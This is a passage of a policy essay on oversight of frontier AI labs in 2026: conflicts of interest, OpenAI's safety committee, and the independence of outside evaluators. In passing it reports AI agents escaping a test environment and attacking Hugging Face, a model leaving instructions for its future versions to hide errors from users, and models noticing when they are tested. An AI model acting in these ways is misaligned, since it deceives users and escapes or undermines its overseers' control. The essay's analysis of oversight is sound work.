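Such a contract could affect our adviser far more than the rule itself would. If criticising the lab put the whole $2 million at risk, the threat would be 100 times as large as the $20,000 stake. It would also apply to criticism of the lab on any subject. The lab wouldn't need to enforce the contract, because uncertainty could be enough to keep a careful person quiet.

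A committee could require members to show that they have no contract restricting what they can say about a lab, or to obtain a written release from it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The law doesn't cover general criticism or outside advisers. Someone who is legally free to speak may also stay quiet to keep a lab's fees or early access to its models.

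### The EU's panel and US advisory committees

The EU's scientific panel uses several of these tools. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from holding jobs or compromising contracts with AI providers during their term. It also requires them to declare anything that might reasonably look like a conflict, including the circumstances of close family members, and to update the declaration when something changes. The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

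The independence rules don't ban shares or set a cooling-off period. Our adviser could probably join the panel if they declared the $2 million and the shares didn't come with a contract that compromised their independence. The Commission could then keep them away from work on that lab. Someone still bound by a non-disparagement agreement would find it harder to join, because that agreement is a contract with a provider. The rules don't expressly cover a contract between a lab and a member's employer, such as a testing organisation.

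The panel's voting rules also limit what one member can do. A majority of members must support a formal alert to the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model, and at least a third must support a request for information from a provider. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish individual votes or dissents.

Some members of US federal advisory committees are "special government employees", who work for the government part-time and are supposed to give their own independent judgement. Others are representatives, who openly speak for a group such as an industry or a trade union. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to special government employees but not to representatives.

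As a special government employee, our adviser would normally have to sell the shares, stay out of work on the rule or get a waiver. An official can grant a waiver if the need for the person's services outweighs the possible conflict. For general rules, an exemption for small holdings covers up to $25,000 in a company's publicly traded shares. Our adviser wouldn't qualify, because the limit applies to the $2 million holding, not the $20,000 loss. If the lab sent the same person as an industry representative, they could keep the shares and argue against the rule, because representatives aren't expected to be neutral.

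| The adviser's tie | EU scientific panel | US special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a lab | Not allowed | Allowed; may often work on general rules that affect the lab only as one of a group |
| Shares in a lab | Allowed, but the member must declare them | Usually recusal, sale or a waiver, unless the holding is small |
| Past job at a lab | Allowed | Allowed; usually a year's recusal from matters in which the lab is a party |
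| Declaration of interests | Public | Usually confidential |

The EU is therefore stricter about jobs and more open with the public, while the US is stricter about shares. A committee would need both sets of rules to protect itself from our adviser's conflicts, and even then the adviser could hope for a job at the lab.

### Paul Christiano's two posts

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is a harder test than our imaginary shareholder, because he joined a lab's board while keeping a government job. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a Senior Technical Advisor at CAISI, the government unit that tests frontier models. He became a full director of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a member of its Safety and Security Committee. (On the board of the company itself he is a non-voting observer, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described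 him as joining both boards.)

Reports differ on his government role. Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department. The Foundation described his CAISI post in the present tense, and it is probably the better source because it appointed him.

In his government job, Christiano will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". He therefore won't evaluate Anthropic's models either, which reduces the risk that he favors the company because of his old friendship with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, or judges it harshly because it competes with OpenAI.

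The announcement doesn't mention general standards, which CAISI also works on. If CAISI drafted a standard on how labs should isolate a model from the internet during training, it wouldn't name OpenAI or evaluate any model, but it could make OpenAI rebuild expensive systems. The standard could count as an "OpenAI-related matter" because OpenAI would be among the few companies affected, or as a matter for the whole industry.

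Federal conflict law may fill some of this gap. It treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if the official is one of its directors, and the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, according to KPBS (2025). The law also applies to policies that focus on a small, identifiable group, which developers of frontier models probably are. Christiano might therefore need a waiver to work on a standard written for those developers. The argument is weaker if the standard is voluntary and its effect on OpenAI's value is speculative, and weaker still if the standard applies to every business that uses AI. The announcement could have settled the matter by also covering standards for frontier developers.

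Recusal at CAISI also doesn't remove the information Christiano already has. He worked on government evaluations of several labs' models and now helps to oversee one of those labs, OpenAI. Confidentiality rules can stop him from repeating what he learned about OpenAI's competitors, but he can't forget it when he judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

The case for having Christiano on OpenAI's committee is strong. He led alignment research at OpenAI and knows how the government tests models. He is also unusually worried about AI for a company insider. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He argued that a lab can reduce the danger on its own by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risks and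 slowing down when necessary. He also wrote that by joining he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every lab by behaviour and results they can verify.

Some observers quoted by Financial News suspected that labs hire such people to influence regulation. OpenAI probably wouldn't gain much influence over CAISI from an official who stays out of everything to do with OpenAI. But despite his recusal, other CAISI staff may find it awkward to criticise a lab whose safety their colleague helps to oversee.

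The case for keeping the government post is weaker. Model evaluations were a large part of Christiano's work at CAISI, so these recusals rule out much of what the government would want him to do. He may still be useful on research methods, and CAISI can't easily find others with his knowledge. But Financial News reported that he gave up a role in overseeing Anthropic when he joined the government in 2024. Giving up the CAISI post in 2026 would similarly have ended the conflict, and nobody would have had to interpret "OpenAI-related".

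### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

The committee's powers determine how much good an independent-minded member could do. OpenAI created it in May 2024 after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling highly capable AI. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, it became an independent board committee after a 90-day review. Altman had left by then. Zico Kolter chaired the committee, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

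Its powers became part of a formal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that gives the committee several powers and protections:

- It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area.
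- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- When its members decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

These powers are much stronger than those of most advisory committees, but they have limits. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. Its directors also oversee a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI. KPBS valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion in 2025, so a rule that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. Committee members are not allowed to consider that loss, but nobody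 can check whether they do.

The two boards also overlap, and Bret Taylor chairs both. To create some distance, Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not be directors of the company. Christiano's appointment, less than two months before the deadline, fits that requirement. California's version differs slightly because it calls for a "current" Foundation director in addition to Kolter, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

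It is much less clear how the committee uses its powers. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a prominent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He thought the commitments could be a big deal or only "words on paper".

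The events of 2026 didn't settle that question. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, Kolter still hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The power to halt a release couldn't have prevented an attack during testing, but the committee's authority over development might have.

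OpenAI later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. But OpenAI didn't say whether the committee had insisted on this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" makes it unclear which decisions reach the committee.

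On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing safeguards, blaming a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the committee's parent body, the Foundation, among the defendants. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and they don't show that the committee failed. The committee may have privately demanded better safeguards, which OpenAI may have adopted or ignored.

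The committee could make itself easier to judge without revealing company secrets. For example, it could report each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and whether any member dissented.

### Protecting safety staff inside a lab

Even a powerful committee needs accurate information, and most of it comes from the company's employees. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, described this weakness at OpenAI in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group, and the company's written framework didn't protect its members or the Preparedness team from dismissal. Caputo pointed out that the board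 was relying on groups controlled by the chief executive for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

Caputo proposed giving safety staff protections similar to those of independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can't remove them without good cause, and the bank doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. This makes it harder for a president to pressure the bank into stimulating the economy before an election. Under Caputo's proposal, the board would have to ratify the appointment of safety staff, who couldn't be removed at will, and a separate fund would pay for their work.

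Suppose that a week before a model's release, a safety researcher finds that it can help someone build a weapon. At present, a manager who wants to meet the deadline may control the researcher's pay, promotion and team. Under Caputo's plan, the researcher could report the problem to the board, and the manager couldn't respond by dismissing the researcher or cutting the team's budget. The fund must not depend on the company's growth, or the researcher would again have a reason to want the release to succeed. For the same reason, it would make sense to pay such staff in cash rather than shares, although Caputo doesn't discuss this.

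Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions down and use money that could go to beneficial products. He also notes that US courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies as a limit on the president's power. Companies have an additional problem, because managers would find it hard to replace protected staff who were mistaken or lazy. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for misconduct or serious neglect, would reduce that risk.

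A dispute in 2026 showed how little outsiders know about such teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company told ETV Bharat that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts may partly describe the same reorganisation in different words. If the board had to approve major changes to the team and publish its decision, people wouldn't need to rely on anonymous sources or a spokesperson to learn whether it still existed.

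These protections would still depend on the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but within days he had returned and most of them had left. Caputo concludes that labs would need outside regulation even if they adopted his plan, because the directors who can protect a safety team could be replaced.

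## Can outside evaluators stay independent of the labs they examine?

A lab can replace the directors and safety staff who are supposed to restrain it, so critics, and now several labs, want outsiders to check its work. Voluntary rules especially need such checks, because the public can rarely see whether a lab follows them and breaking them usually carries no penalty. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argued that outside assessments help confirm its safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more visible. The White House accord also includes an outside auditor or evaluator.

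Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release by giving them questions or tasks and studying what they do. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that a test's results in one setting may not hold in another, and that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab with access to its models, records and staff, can also examine how the lab trained a model and what the model did when employees used it.

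A lab can influence an outside evaluation by choosing the evaluator, paying for the work, or controlling what the evaluator sees or publishes. The best evidence is about payment and comes from Indian factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to have regular audits by private firms. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

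The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team revisited some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these re-checks.

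Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that they weren't simply careless. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't just due to which audit firms took part.

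Average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. This result is more important for AI because it suggests that honest reports can change what companies do when a regulator can act on them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central pool and the re-checks. It does show that auditors who depended on the factories for their income produced very unreliable reports, and that auditors could do much better under different rules.

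Suppose an AI lab pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of being rehired after a favourable report but a 50% chance after an adverse one. Because of that 40-point drop, reporting a serious problem has an expected cost to the evaluator of $400,000 a year, even if nobody at the lab makes a threat. If a public body assigned the evaluators and paid them from a pool, their chance of getting work the next year wouldn't depend on whether the lab liked the report, and that cost would disappear.

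Having a second team re-check an evaluator's report makes lying more expensive. If the second team had a 25% chance of exposing a false report, and exposure would cost the evaluator $2 million in future work, the expected cost of lying would be $500,000. An evaluator that stood to gain less than that by lying would be better off being honest, even if the lab still chose its own evaluator.

But a chimney is much easier to re-check than an AI model. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings, while two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model hid its intentions or just made a mistake. A second team of evaluators would also need the same version of the model and the same records, which only the lab has.

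### Who pays the evaluators in 2026?

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to the old system in Gujarat. In September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

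Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR reports that the partnership involves getting companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed the possible conflict of interest. An evaluator that sells a lab's products to its own clients may lose sales if it reports that the products are dangerous.

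An evaluator's other business with a lab could easily matter more to it than the evaluation fee. If an evaluator earned $50 million a year from that business, and an adverse report reduced its chance of keeping the work by one percentage point, it would lose $500,000 a year in expected revenue. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. In an open letter, a group of AI evaluators similarly argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab.

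None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient. A large consulting firm has a reputation to protect with many other clients, and it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit with one customer. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. But readers of Faculty's reports will have to take the business relationship into account, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had chosen a firm without one.

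METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is funded by donations, including money from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme based at the conference organiser TED. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. That is stricter than the policy of Miles Brundage's auditing institute AVERI, which accepts donations from lab employees. Transluce, another nonprofit, is working at OpenAI without pay, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

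Refusing a fee doesn't remove all of an evaluator's incentive to please the labs. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it receives give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the labs. An organisation that exists to study frontier models can't do much of its work without access to them. Losing access might therefore hurt METR about as much as losing a contract would hurt a consulting firm, and donors might be less willing to support an evaluator that no lab would admit.

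### How labs choose their evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who examines them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Even critics of the programme mostly accepted that these were serious researchers. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called them "four good picks" in his newsletter, thezvi.

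Evaluators know that a lab that makes good choices this year may not make the same ones next year. The lab can also decide who takes part in an evaluation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable before someone sees an unreleased model. But a lab could also use "confidentiality" to refuse a researcher who had criticised it in public, so it would help if Transluce published how many people OpenAI turned down and the reasons it gave.

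Some of the four have closer ties to OpenAI than others. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as well as what it produces. According to thezvi's account of a report in The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but an evaluator that a lab might still want to buy has an obvious reason to keep the lab interested. Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems in training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

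Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier studies that Apollo conducted with OpenAI, including a test of OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own. Because of this work, Apollo's team knows where to look for problems, but it may also end up judging methods that it helped OpenAI develop or improve.

Personal ties are also common. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with lab employees. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have met the people they assess.

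That's a good argument against requiring evaluators to have no ties at all, but it doesn't mean the lab has to choose them. A public body could choose from the same small group of experts and send the person with friends at OpenAI to evaluate Google DeepMind instead.

### What happened to employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic planned to let evaluators observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, but acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding weren't settled.

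OpenAI's November agreements offer a good deal less. They differ in what each organisation examines and in the limits on its work:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Few published details; main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
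| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one training run at first; a further assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; selected models and tests; no published results on internal-only models |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended.)

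This access is still valuable. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of training and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo can see training data, rewards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. This material can reveal problems that a test of the finished model might miss. For example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI itself reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

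An employee who hears about a strange result can look it up in the company's messages, ask the person responsible and search the code. Outside assessors may not be able to do the same. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees write to one another, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's announcement, though, lists discussions with researchers among the resources for assessors in general.

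Under Apollo's terms, it can talk to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, and it can suggest names for that list. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An unlisted employee therefore couldn't report to Apollo that a manager ignored a warning without OpenAI knowing they were in contact. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to additional people.

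In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a lab, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the scope they agreed on was "less expansive". According to thezvi, METR had also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. However, METR sets its own priorities within the agreed training run, so OpenAI can't tell it to look only at harmless behaviour.

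None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which thezvi considers the most important gap. An assessor could conclude that a model behaved well throughout training without learning whether managers had skipped a required review before its release. Yet OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work.

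In its defence, OpenAI says that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's, but it and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. A pilot is a sensible start for a company that has never let outsiders work this way, but OpenAI's pilot doesn't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised.

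In early December, a short EconoTimes report, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), suggested that the scope was shrinking further. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to cover testing and internal use as well. If the report is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer some of its questions firmly.

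Labs can also limit access by giving evaluators little time, and they have done so in ordinary testing too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Even if SecureBio's report was honest, it could have missed a problem that would have taken two weeks to find.

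### Who decides what evaluators publish?

When Amodei called for embedded evaluators, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of its talks.

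The labs were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab could learn how it trains its best model and take that knowledge to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

The worry is legitimate, but both measures have drawbacks. Employees will be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching. An evaluator who can work for only one lab at a time depends more on that lab and has fewer chances to notice that its safeguards are worse than a competitor's. A long waiting period between labs would have a similar effect. OpenAI's rules for the November programme include conflict disclosures and waiting ("cool off") periods.

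It's also hard to separate secrets from safety evidence. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a particular reward during training taught a model to conceal its mistakes. The design of the reward may be a valuable secret, but it's also the evidence for the finding. If the lab removes it from the report, the evaluator can still say that the model learned to conceal mistakes, but outsiders can't check the explanation or look for the same fault elsewhere.

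Anthropic told Reuters that the account of it seeking significant control didn't apply to all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, their conclusions and what they publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

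A right to approve a report gives a lab much more power than a right to remove secrets from it, because the lab can delay or block the report for any reason. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. When METR later assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The second arrangement is better because METR could refuse changes it considered misleading.

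Apollo has negotiated some useful protections with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't answer.

The rule on what employees say is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says the team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Caution is reasonable because an employee can be wrong or have a grudge, but the rule gives OpenAI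 some control over whether testimony that may be about its own failures is published.

Under a different restriction, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, so the restriction covers the kind of system that caused the most serious known incident. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The committee can halt a release, so sharing the findings could do a lot of good if it acts on them, though outsiders probably wouldn't find out whether it did.

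Both organisations can tell the public about the conditions they work under. Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can at least tell whether it 

looked and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look. This also gives OpenAI slightly more reason to grant access, because a long list of declined requests would be embarrassing.

Evaluators may also hold back without being asked to. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The work was meant to take two days but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and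 they praised the access it eventually gave them.

But they also said that concern about deterring labs from inviting outside investigators after future incidents had influenced their drafting and editing decisions. The concern is understandable, since a report that ended all such investigations could do more harm than a slightly gentler one. A paid auditor feels the same pressure about the next contract. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it still had a reason to consider whether OpenAI would invite it back.

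### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now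 wanted to quietly walk back.

A lab has to be able to act against an employee who gives away secrets, and a disclosure isn't always acceptable just because an outsider has good intentions. If the three broke a clear rule, OpenAI had a case for dismissing them. The researchers had seen the negotiations at first hand, and the November terms didn't give assessors an employee's access, as they had predicted. That doesn't settle whether the dismissals were fair, because OpenAI could have been right to protect the information even if it was wrong to limit the assessors' access.

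Engineers on Apollo's approved list now know that colleagues lost their jobs, fairly or not, over information they shared in a similar project. They may answer only the questions they are asked. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but private evaluators don't count as authorities. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September that listed protection from retaliation among the minimum conditions for outside evaluation.

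OpenAI could reduce the problem by stating in writing what employees may tell assessors and by letting the Safety and Security Committee decide disputed cases before anyone is punished. Under Transluce's agreement, assessors can already take disagreements over access and redactions to that committee, and employees would need a similar route.

### What state law can add

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told NPR that labs can almost dictate terms to evaluators because they have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that, under any such law, it also matters who appoints the auditor and who pays.

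California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme, so a lab can avoid an evaluator it dislikes by not taking part. A state can refuse to approve careless evaluators, which protects the public from the worst of them. But if a lab can choose which approved evaluator to pay, evaluators will compete for its business, as they would in the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, also from California, would have required people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. It would also have barred auditors, in some circumstances, from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. That restriction addresses the incentive to please a possible future employer, which changes to the audit fee wouldn't affect. But a company could still choose and pay its own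 auditor from the register, so an auditor who wanted to be hired again would have the same $400,000 incentive to be lenient.

The same questions apply to Illinois's SB 315. A legal duty to have an audit can stop a lab from dropping audits after a bad report, which a voluntary scheme can't do. But the duty alone doesn't stop the lab from hiring a more agreeable auditor. To prevent that, a statute would have to take the choice of auditor away from the lab, or at least make it hard to replace an auditor after an adverse finding.

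A law modelled on Gujarat would go further. Suppose six labs each paid $5 million a year into a public fund. A state agency could assign evaluators to labs, pay the evaluators from this $30 million, and have a second team repeat part of the work. Labs could object to an evaluator with a tie to a competitor, but they couldn't choose a replacement. The agency could also set the minimum access evaluators receive and settle disputes over redactions, with the power to see the confidential material.

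This would be harder to run for AI than for factories. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and not all of them can study every kind of risk. Purely random assignment might send a biology specialist to examine a lab's cybersecurity, so the agency would have to choose at random among people with the right skills. Sometimes there may be only one. The agency would also need enough expertise to notice a poor evaluation. Without it, the agency would have to take the evaluators' word for the results, even though they would no longer depend on the labs for their fees.
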